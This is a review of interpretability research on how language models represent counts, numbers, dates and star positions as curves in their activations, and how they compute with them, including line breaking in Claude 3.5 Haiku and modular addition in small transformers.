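Haiku solves this with several heads that rotate the count by different amounts. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and between 15 and 20. The second's changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of these outputs is a two-dimensional curve on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others must exist to supply the curvature. Several layers contain such groups of about three heads.

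### Deciding whether the next word fits

In the "aluminum" prompt, 8 characters remain on the line, and the next word needs 9, including the space. "Tin" would need only 4. The features that detect the approaching boundary, about a third of the way through the model, don't depend on the length of the next word, so Haiku has to combine that length with the number of characters remaining later in the model.

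Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and are only moderately curved. Adding the average for i characters remaining to the average for a next token of j characters gives a point in the combined space. A plane separates the points where the token fits from those where it doesn't.

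In the simplest version, i is the horizontal coordinate and j the vertical one. "Aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" is at (8, 4), on opposite sides of the diagonal i = j. If both quantities pushed the activation in the same direction, only their sum would be available, and 8 characters remaining with a 9-character word would look the same as 9 remaining with an 8-character word. Pushing in opposite directions would also work, since it would give i − j directly, but orthogonality keeps both quantities available for other purposes.

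On real text, the plane predicted with an AUC of 0.91 whether the next token should be a newline. This means a randomly chosen place for a newline scored higher than a randomly chosen place without one 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from Haiku's incorrect predictions of the next word.

Sparse features show the same step. The most influential feature in the attribution graph fires when the next word would exceed the line-length limit, and it raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a boundary feature. Other features suppress the newline when the next word only just fits.

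Whether Haiku breaks a line appears to depend mainly on the most likely next word. It doesn't seem to follow a more general rule of giving the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without newlines, and the two distributions were quite different.

### Changing the perceived count

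Two kinds of intervention support this account. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues took the mean activations for each character count and removed their leading components from one early layer. This greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a newline but had little effect otherwise. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same dimension. Removing the subspace for characters remaining had a similarly selective effect.

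In the second, they changed the count that Haiku perceives at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

x* = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They did this in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", setting the count at "also" six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. Replacing only the part of the averages in the six-dimensional count subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Replacing the estimate of characters remaining also changed the newline prediction.

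These interventions, like most of those in the previous section, test the subspace rather than the curve's shape. The boundary heads are better evidence that the model uses the shape.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B's line breaking by improving its count curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) had already found such a curve in several open models, including this one, but had not tested the attention heads. In layer 5, the class means form something like a helix in three dimensions. Removing these dimensions sharply increased the line-breaking error, while removing three random ones had little effect.

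Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of additional weights in the first six layers to bring the class means closer to an ideal helix. The training never used the model's outputs, but the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the text reduced it to 4.6.

However, copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model barely helped, leaving an error of 12.9 characters. Copying a different low-dimensional subspace, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement, so training toward the helix must also have improved something outside the three helix coordinates. Later layers may use more than the clean curve that researchers can read out.

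### Strings that disrupt the count

If Haiku uses the last newline as a reference point, a string that draws the heads' attention away from it should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a string by checking what the counting heads attend to in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to source code, some of these heads attend to the marker "@@" instead of the previous newline. This makes sense because the marker can be a better place to start counting in a diff.

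Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads then attended to the marker as well as the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. They compare this to visual illusions in which surrounding shapes make a line look longer or shorter.

To see how specific the effect was, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Before the insertions, Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings lowered this moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few strings, mostly ones associated with code such as ">>" and "}}", lowered it much more. The strings that diverted the most attention in the counting heads also tended to lower the newline's probability the most.

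The illusion also occurred in a second test, where the prompt asked Haiku to compare the lengths of two lines, regardless of the order of the answer choices. When the text after "@@" was itself longer than the other line, Haiku chose the other line as shorter, as we would expect if the count partly restarted at the marker. This makes it less likely that the illusion occurs only because strings like "@@" make the text look like code, where different rules for line breaks apply.

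### What remains unexplained

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest line so far or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. In the "aluminum" prompt, the first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, so the limit is at least 49. The second line starts with "the", which would have brought the first line to 53, so the limit is at most 52. "Aluminum" fits only if the limit is 51 or 52, so the text doesn't fully determine the right answer. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how close Haiku comes to the best possible inference.

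They also leave open how Haiku handles uncertainty in its count, documents whose line width changes, and several likely next words of different lengths. Words that span several tokens are another problem, because the next token is shorter than the word. The separating plane can't be the whole mechanism in such cases.

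## How does a model add with circles?

Haiku's boundary heads rotate the curve of character counts by a fixed angle. Adding two numbers on a circle is also a rotation, but one of the numbers sets the angle, so no fixed linear map can do it. The network has to multiply two quantities or use some other non-linear operation.

### Adding angles

On a clock, the twelve hours form a circle and each hour adds 30 degrees, so hour 8 is at 240 degrees and hour 6 is at 180. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or hour 2. So six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, and the wrap past 12 needs no extra step.

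A network has the coordinates of the two points rather than their angles α and β. It can still get the coordinates of the sum from products:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Hour 8 has the coordinates (−0.50, −0.87) and hour 6 has (−1, 0). The two formulas give 0.50 and 0.87, which are the coordinates of hour 2. To pick an answer, the network can take the dot product of this point with the point for each candidate. If the candidate's angle is γ, the dot product is cos(α + β − γ). Hour 2 scores 1.00, and hours 1 and 3 score 0.87. This last step is linear, so the only difficult part is computing the products in the two formulas.

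### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. The network first memorised its training examples, which were 30% of all pairs. It learned to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training examples.

The network had placed the numbers on five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a full turn apart. With only one circle, the right answer would beat the runner-up by just 0.0015, so a small error could change the result. But the runner-up differs from circle to circle. If we add up the scores from all five circles with equal weights, the right answer gets 5 and no other answer gets more than 2.59. Such networks use three to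 eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

The evidence for the method includes the products themselves. Along one direction in the perceptron layer, the main terms of the output were

44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β,

with nearly equal coefficients, as the identity requires. A multiple of cos(α + β) explained 93% of the variance along this direction. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

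*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the clock and described an alternative, the pizza. Attention can multiply because both its weights and the vectors it averages depend on the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed those weights, attention could only add, and the network learned the pizza method instead.

The pizza method starts from the midpoint between the two points. For hours 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), in the direction of hour 7. Doubling that angle gives hour 2 again. Other pairs with the same answer, such as 11 and 3, have their midpoint in the opposite direction, towards hour 1. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains the midpoint. An absolute value is enough for that, and two neurons can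 compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. Hours 2 and 8 have the same midpoint as hours 3 and 9, the centre of the circle, although the sums differ. More generally, the score for each candidate is

|cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ),

so it shrinks as the two numbers move apart. In the network with fixed attention, this formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Using several circles again makes up for the weakness, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. With one circle the network got 33% of its answers right, and with three it got 91%.

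### Do clocks and pizzas belong together?

These two methods seemed to show that similar networks can learn unrelated algorithms from the same data. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both networks in fact use the same class of manifolds. They start from a formula for the input that a first-layer neuron receives before its ReLU:

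cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ′),

where the phases φ and φ′ vary from neuron to neuron. Now take all the neurons with the same frequency. If φ equals φ′ in every neuron, their joint input depends on only two numbers, cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β. These trace a filled disc, which is the pizza. If the two phases are independent, the joint input depends on all four of cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β, which trace a torus. Adding the two cosines and the two sines turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

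Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran PCA on the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two components captured more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons with the same frequency. A clock's circle would also fit in two dimensions, but it would leave the middle empty, and in both networks the points filled a disc. Across 703 trained models, neurons in both kinds of transformer also responded most strongly when the two numbers were about equal, as expected if their phases match. Networks that received the two number vectors side by side formed a torus instead. Persistent homology mostly found discs in the first layer of the transformers, and discs or circles in later layers.

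They conclude that the pure clock doesn't arise in practice. The theorem gives this conclusion limited support, since its formula for the neurons contains no products of α and β and so excludes the clock by assumption. The discs in the published clock network are stronger evidence, but they describe the input to the first layer of neurons, and the network still has to compute the sum from that input. Nanda and colleagues found cos(α + β) after the ReLU, which is compatible with a disc before it. The dispute is therefore mainly about how these networks carry out the multiplication.

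Circles can also be hard to see. Earlier analyses of networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime found every frequency at once and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a pattern appears when we write the numbers as powers of a suitable base and order them by exponent. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network multiplies by adding these exponents on a clock.

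### The number helix

Language models learn addition from general text, and ordinary sums don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation at a number a as a linear combination of nine functions:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

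With one period, this would be an ordinary helix with a as the position along its axis, but here four circles, one for each period, share the axis. The circle with period 2 is only two points, because its sine is zero at every whole number and its cosine only separates even from odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 because a Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations peaked there. They chose 100 partly because we write numbers in base 10.

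The short periods make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart. On a circle of radius 1 with period 100, neighbours are 0.06 apart. Adding circles of the same radius with periods 10, 5 and 2 raises the distance to 2.40, as ripples raise the resolution of the character-count curve. In GPT-J, the gain is smaller because the short-period circles have smaller radii. A straight line would be a poor substitute for the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

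To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number with the fitted point for a. They then measured how much the logit of the correct answer for a rose, at the layer where the effect was largest:

| Replacement | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| Actual activation for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight axis | 6.83 |
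| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The helix accounts for 86% of the full effect, and most of that comes from the circles. The straight axis may matter more for comparing numbers, as in the model that Hindupur and colleagues trained to find a maximum. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of numbers. But the principal components did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, which suggests that GPT-J's number representations have structure beyond the helix.

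Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. Perceptron layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted sines and cosines, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

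Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so it remains a hypothesis that GPT-J uses the clock's trigonometric identities there. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the helix well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 74% were off by exactly 10. Such an answer is in the right place on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and wrong only on the coarse circle. A failure to carry could also produce these errors, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry. For sums of several numbers, however, *The Shape of Addition* attributes errors to carrying. It describes activations that group by digit and vary continuously with the carry, so noise can push the carry over a threshold.

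### An addition module in Llama

Since Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, it could find the month six months after August by rotating August halfway round. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, show that it works out 8 + 6 = 14 instead and then converts 14 into February:

1. Attention copies "six" to the last token at around layer 15, and the month follows by layer 18.
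2. The perceptron layer in layer 18 combines them into a representation of 14.
3. Later layers turn 14 into February. A circle of months becomes reliably detectable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

The same perceptron layer adds days to weekdays, hours to times on a 24-hour clock, and plain numbers to each other.

Feucht and colleagues located this step by patching subspaces found with DAS. Just before the perceptron layer, they could swap either the starting value or the number to add in more than 93% of tests on months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, their success rate for swapping the month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could swap the sum. For plain addition, they could swap the two inputs separately only 62 to 64% of the time, even before the layer.

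DAS can find pathways that a model doesn't normally use, so patching between tasks is a stronger test. Copying the contents of the subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make Llama answer 14. Patches from month questions into sums produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. They never made a month more likely. Patches from sums into questions about months, weekdays or hours gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

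Llama's mistakes also support this. With offsets of up to 24 months, it answered every question correctly if the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. Adding on a circle of months would not explain this gap, because going from December to January on a circle is no harder than going from March to April. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, patching its activations into a sum revealed the correct total 63% of the time, so many of these errors arise when it converts the total into a month.

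Within layer 18, just 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the total, do most of the work. Feucht and colleagues switched them off, and in a separate test switched off all the other neurons in the layer:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |
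| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

Each neuron's activity repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases, and its output lies mainly in the plane for the same period. For 6 + 8, the neurons with period 5 together point to 4, as do those with period 10, while those with period 20 point to 14. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability to neighbouring months, which fits the idea that short periods help distinguish the answer from nearby ones.

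Llama's neurons are also well suited to multiplication. Each one takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the results. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one of these sums mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. The clock needs this kind of multiplication, but nobody has shown that the neurons compute its trigonometric identities.

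The results are least consistent for weekdays. Some of the patching results make sense only if Monday counts as 5, while steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Does the model compute on the circle?

Patching between tasks largely rules out the idea that the model adds by rotating the circle of months. Rotation would put 2 and 14 in the same place, but the patched sums came out as 14. The earlier interventions on the weekday and month circles are compatible with this result because they changed the day or month before the model turned it into a number.

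It is harder to tell whether the model computes with the number circles. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls them "real computational objects", mainly because steering along them works. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the sines and cosines on plain addition only, then used them to set the total to a chosen value in all four tasks. On average, the answers moved as predicted. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and steering largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". The experiment also can't show whether the model rotates anything within the planes, because it tests only whether the planes matter.

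Periodic activity can have a simpler explanation than rotation, such as a lookup table. In either case, the activity of a neuron that responds to the last digit of a sum repeats every ten numbers. Any code for the ten digits, even an arbitrary one, can be written as a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. In arbitrary codes, the waves with periods 3.33 and 2.5 would on average be as strong as those with periods 10 and 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark report peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, which is some evidence against a completely arbitrary code.

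Peaks are weak evidence by themselves. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found nearly equivalent wave patterns in the number embeddings of different model families. *Convergent Evolution* found peaks at the same periods even in how often each number occurs in text. It also compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, trained on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from its embeddings better than chance. The average embeddings for the ten digits differed, but individual embeddings varied too much in the same directions for the probe to tell the digits apart.

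Nanda and colleagues had better evidence for their small network because they checked the formula that links its inputs to its output. For Llama, one could set the angles of both inputs just before the layer 18 perceptron, keeping the inputs at their natural size and including angles between those for whole numbers. If the layer rotates, the output angle should always be the sum of the two input angles. If it uses a lookup table, the output should stay near the angles for whole numbers or blend several of them.

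## How general are the findings?

Goodfire calls the evidence for curved structure in neural networks "abundant and undeniable". One of its newer examples is a curve in a model of chemical marks on DNA, which revealed a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Bhalla and colleagues report that outputs change smoothly along the curves for colour and temperature, for instance when a model names a colour from its hex code. This is broad evidence that curves exist, but researchers have traced how a model computes with them in far fewer cases, mainly line breaking in one Anthropic model and arithmetic in a few open ones.

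How widely a curve occurs should depend on its origin. If the statistics of text produce the circle of months, as Karkada and colleagues argue, any model trained on similar text should have one. A curve that a model learns for a task, such as counting characters, may be missing from models that never learned that task.

### The counting curve in open models

*Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, January 2026) plots the class means for the character count in Llama 3.1 8B. The page is an unfinished draft that mentions differences from Anthropic's result but has placeholder text in place of the findings. Sinii and Nikita Balagansky published the finished study with T-Tech a month later, so the two publications count as one reproduction.

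They wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted a newline in the right places. They then trained a linear probe for the character count at every layer and ran PCA on the class means at the best layer.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
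| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (whole family) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The class means follow a smooth, ordered path in the models with a high R² and a less coherent one in the others. Tiling also appears in Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, where the 20 SAE features that vary most with the count peak at positions spread across almost the whole line, and many are active on only one stretch of it. The features' automatically generated labels often did not describe this role.

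T-Tech reports two differences from the original study. In the open models, the count was never clearest in the first two layers, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku has an accurate count almost immediately. The helix was cleanest in the first three components, with little consistent structure in the next three, where Haiku's curve has a further twist. The open models' counts are also coarser than Haiku's. If the counts are spread evenly over the line, the R² values for the best three models correspond to typical errors of 16 to 20 characters, compared with about four for Haiku. The capacity argument predicts both fewer bends and lower resolution, though a linear probe can also miss information that the activations contain.

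The angles that T-Tech measured are weak evidence for a helix. They are the angles of the class means in the plane of the first two principal components. In Llama, the angle moved in the same direction at 99% of steps, and a linear fit gave one full turn per 155 characters with an R² of 0.98. But PCA of a random walk produces an arch along which the angle also changes steadily. The same fit to a random walk of 150 steps would give one turn per 184 steps, with an equally high R². The variance is stronger evidence, because three components explain 97% of it in Llama and only 83% in a long random walk.

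Larger models aren't always better at breaking lines. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 20% of the newlines, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 64%. T-Tech suspects that training data explains the difference, since some models were trained on more text with fixed line widths, but didn't test this. A readable count doesn't guarantee accurate line breaking either. Pythia 160M has a clearer count than Gemma 3 4B by this measure, yet breaks lines far less accurately than any Gemma 3 model.

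### Brackets, indentation and tables

The reproduction covers the curve and its tiling but not the attention heads that rotate the curve in Haiku. Bassi and Tomar also examined heads, for several other ordered variables in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They gave each head a twist score, defined as one minus the correlation between the distances among the class means before and after applying the head's query matrix. A score near zero means the head largely preserves the arrangement of the means.

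| Variable | Best probe score | Components for 90% of variance | Highest twist, Gemma | Highest twist, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, 0–10 | 53–57% | 1 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.13 |
| Table column, 0–8 | 98–100% | 1 | not reported | not reported |
| Indentation, 0–5 | 94–95% | 2–3 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row, 0–14 | 75–82% | 1–4 | 0.14–0.22 | 0.24 |
| Power of ten, 0–8 | R² 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0.21–0.29 | 0.72 |

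Bassi and Tomar propose that clean one-dimensional curves form when the token itself reveals the value, as they think it does for brackets and table columns. For indentation and table rows, the attention heads have to assemble the shape. Bassi and Tomar found no orderly shape for the size of a number.

The rule is presented as tentative, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Haiku's character count depends on every token in the line, and the curve for that count is very clean. A bracket token doesn't reveal its depth either, because the same token can occur at any depth. The bracket probes reached at least 99% accuracy on their training data but just over 50% on new data, so they probably learned shortcuts.

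The number of components also reflects the embedding dimension of the class means, so Haiku's curve, though one-dimensional, would count as roughly six-dimensional. One component can also dominate when there is no curve. In layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the means for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and the mean for depth 0 lies apart from them. Much of that apparent curve may only reflect whether any bracket is open.

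The negative result for the size of numbers applies only to their power of ten. Each class mean averages over a range such as 10 to 99, which largely removes the short-period circles that other researchers found in number representations. Bassi and Tomar point out that none of the top 20 SAE features rises or falls steadily with magnitude. This doesn't rule out a curve, because the features that tile Haiku's curve each peak at some count and so don't rise or fall steadily either. They also report that the tuning curves are erratic, which is better evidence that this label has no orderly curve.

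The highest twist for indentation among Qwen's heads is 2.4 to 3.8 times that in the Gemma models, although the probes work equally well in all three models. The heads in Qwen that twist strongly for indentation also kept the levels roughly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77, while those that twist strongly for magnitude scrambled the order, with correlations of at most 0.23. But with only six levels, about one random order in ten would reach 0.77.

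Bassi and Tomar attribute the contrast to architecture, but the models also differ in training data. Extreme activations are another possible cause. In Qwen's middle layers, the first component's share of the variance jumps to almost 100% for indentation and table rows. Transformers often have a very large activation at the first token of a text, which would pull the mean for level zero far from the other means and could inflate the twist score.

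They also swapped the three main directions of each set of means between tokens with different values. For indentation, this lowered probe accuracy by 49 to 67 percentage points, while swapping random directions changed it by about 0.1 points. This shows where the information is, but they didn't test whether the swap changes what the models write.

### Comparing numbers along a line

The clearest negative finding concerns picking the larger of a pair of two-digit numbers, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does perfectly. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". At the token for the first number, the activations in layer 13 follow a curve. To find out which part of the curve matters, the researchers copied parts of the activation from this prompt into one with 12 and 61. If the copied part encodes the size of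 99, the model should now pick the first number, 12.

The model answered 12 in such cases, not 99, so it computes which position holds the larger number and then reads the number from that position. In the table, an answer is a success if it began with the predicted digit.

| Copied part | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction at the number's own token, layer 13 | 94% | 79% |
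| The entire activation at that token, layer 13 | 7% | 98% |
| The plane for both numbers, layer 14 | 81% | 95% |

The computation has three main steps:

1. Each number's position along one direction increases with its size, though not in proportion.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the token of the second, along a direction almost perpendicular to the second number's. The two add up to a point in a plane, where a straight line separates the pairs with a larger first number from the rest.
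3. Neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of the two numbers, and neurons in layer 15 combine them into a comparison that works over the whole range. Just 12 of the 37,888 neurons in these layers do much of the work.

This is more like the last step of line breaking, where Haiku determines whether the next word fits, than the earlier step, where it rotates one curve to match another.

The evidence for the first number relies partly on copying a single direction. This worked far better than copying the whole activation, so the rest of the activation must normally counteract the change. Hindupur and colleagues found the direction with DAS, so it may be one that the model hardly uses. They acknowledge this risk and cite the heads and neurons as additional evidence. The risk is lower for the second number because its direction is the first principal component.

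One direction is largely enough for comparing the two numbers, but other directions help determine what the model writes. When the researchers copied the entire activation from a prompt with 71 and 89 into one with 71 and 52, the model answered 59, combining the first digit of 52 with the second digit of 89. Copying only the one direction usually left the digits intact.

Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient. They don't claim that the model needs them, or that the curve plays no part in the comparison. Their tests also used numbers at least ten apart with different first digits, so they left out close neighbours, where the capacity argument predicts that bends matter.

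Given three numbers, the model marks at each later number whether that number is the largest so far, again using one direction per number. The evidence for this is weaker, because copying these directions shifted the scores of the candidate answers but rarely changed the model's answer.

### One curve with two jobs

A smaller experiment in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* suggests why a model might have a curve but use only a line. Hindupur and colleagues analyzed their minimal attention model, which outputs the largest number so far in a sequence. Its attention score for two numbers is proportional to the dot product of their learned vectors.

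Suppose the current number q is smaller than an earlier maximum m. The model has to attend to m rather than q, so E_q · E_m must exceed E_q · E_q. This is possible only if the vector for m is longer. For attention alone, the simplest arrangement would put all numbers on one ray, with larger numbers farther out. But the vectors also need a component off that ray, because the readout has no constant terms and would otherwise give the same answer for every number.

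They therefore split each vector into a part along a direction p and a remainder,

E_i = a_i p + r_i.

Attention prefers the maximum m to a smaller number k if

a_q(a_m − a_k) + r_q · (r_m − r_k) > 0.

If the first term dominates, the remainder can't reverse the order set by the line. In the trained model, the first principal component serves as p, and the remainder forms the curve. The first component holds 70% of the variance and accounts for nearly all the variation in the attention scores.

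To test whether the order component is separate from the remainder, they gave one number in a sequence the order component of a larger number. If 300 receives the order component of 500, the model should keep reporting 300 until a number above 500 arrives. The model did this at 40% of the positions where the effect could be seen, and it switched to reporting the larger number at under 1%. Replacing the remainder instead changed the reported number at 92% of positions and the order at under 3%. The two components are partly separate, and the separation fails most often for numbers that are close together.

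A linear probe predicted the numbers with an R² of 0.98, but its direction was 78 degrees from the order direction. An accurate probe's direction can therefore be nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls a computation.

A similar curve formed even when the researchers added constant terms to the readout, which would have let it identify numbers arranged along a ray. When they replaced the dot product in the attention score with distance, the dominant order direction disappeared, so that direction depends on dot-product attention.

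The model's design also favours a line. Its query and key matrices are fixed to leave vectors unchanged, so it couldn't learn Haiku's rotation. Unlike a standard transformer, it doesn't normalise its vectors, so it can use their length freely. Hindupur and colleagues present the model as proof that such a division of labour is possible, not that it is common in large networks.

Together with the Qwen results, this makes it likely that which properties of a curve matter depends on the operation. Deciding which of two numbers is larger requires only their order, whereas Haiku's boundary heads need two curves that match along their whole length.

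### A sphere of stars

The positions of stars and constellations form a sphere, which has intrinsic dimension two and embedding dimension three. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for this shape in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. Their 188 objects were 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. Each object appeared in 25 prompts that asked what lies near it in the night sky, without mentioning coordinates.

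They reduced the activations at the last token to eight principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the objects' positions on the sphere. They tested the map by predicting each object's position after fitting to the others. In every model except gpt-oss-120b, the best layers gave an R² of 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guessing. The error is roughly the average spacing of 188 objects on the sky, so most predictions fall in the right region but are not precise.

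In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the sphere is visible in a plot of layer 66. Only the direction that separates stars from constellations is more prominent. The sphere depends strongly on the prompt. With general prompts about an object's age or discovery, it almost disappeared from the first eight components.

Two controls tested whether the activations form a different shape. A flat map of the sky would place some neighbouring objects far apart, at its left and right edges, but the distances between activations showed no sign of the coordinate that creates this gap. A three-dimensional map would place more distant stars farther from the centre, but an object's distance from Earth had no consistent relation to its position in the activations.

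These controls make a flat map unlikely, but a good fit to a sphere may have a simpler explanation. If the similarity between two objects' activations depends only on the angle between the objects, and the objects are spread evenly over a sphere, the first principal components will generally be the sphere's three coordinates, just as they form a circle for months. Nearby objects also tend to have the same answer. Betelgeuse and Rigel are both in Orion, so their activations may be similar because the model is about to write "Orion". Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a harder test than leaving out one star, whose neighbours remain in the fit.

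Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't intervene on the sphere, and they don't know what the models use it for. When they asked for coordinates directly, the models that reason before answering located most of the stars and other non-constellation objects to within one degree. One of these models, gpt-oss-120b, has hardly any readable sphere. An earlier study found that a sphere fits city locations better than a flat map does, so it's doubtful that Berdnikov and Liokumovich were the first, as they believe, to find a curved feature manifold of more than one dimension that can't be split into simpler ones.

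### Which models have researchers studied?

Most of the intervention studies use open models with one to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and GPT families. Studies of models with 30 billion parameters or more have mostly measured shapes without intervening on them. Researchers have traced the use of a curve in detail in only one proprietary chat model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Gurnee and colleagues examined in their line-breaking study.

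No published study appears to examine curves in the strongest current models. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, lists no more work on manifolds after the line-breaking paper of October 2025, up to July 2026. The newest Claude model the feed mentions is Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a study of emotion concepts.

Findings from the smaller models may not hold in larger ones. The circle of months disappeared in small autoencoders once they had enough dimensions, and the same might happen in a much wider residual stream. However, the sky sphere shows that models with over 100 billion parameters do have curved shapes in their activations.
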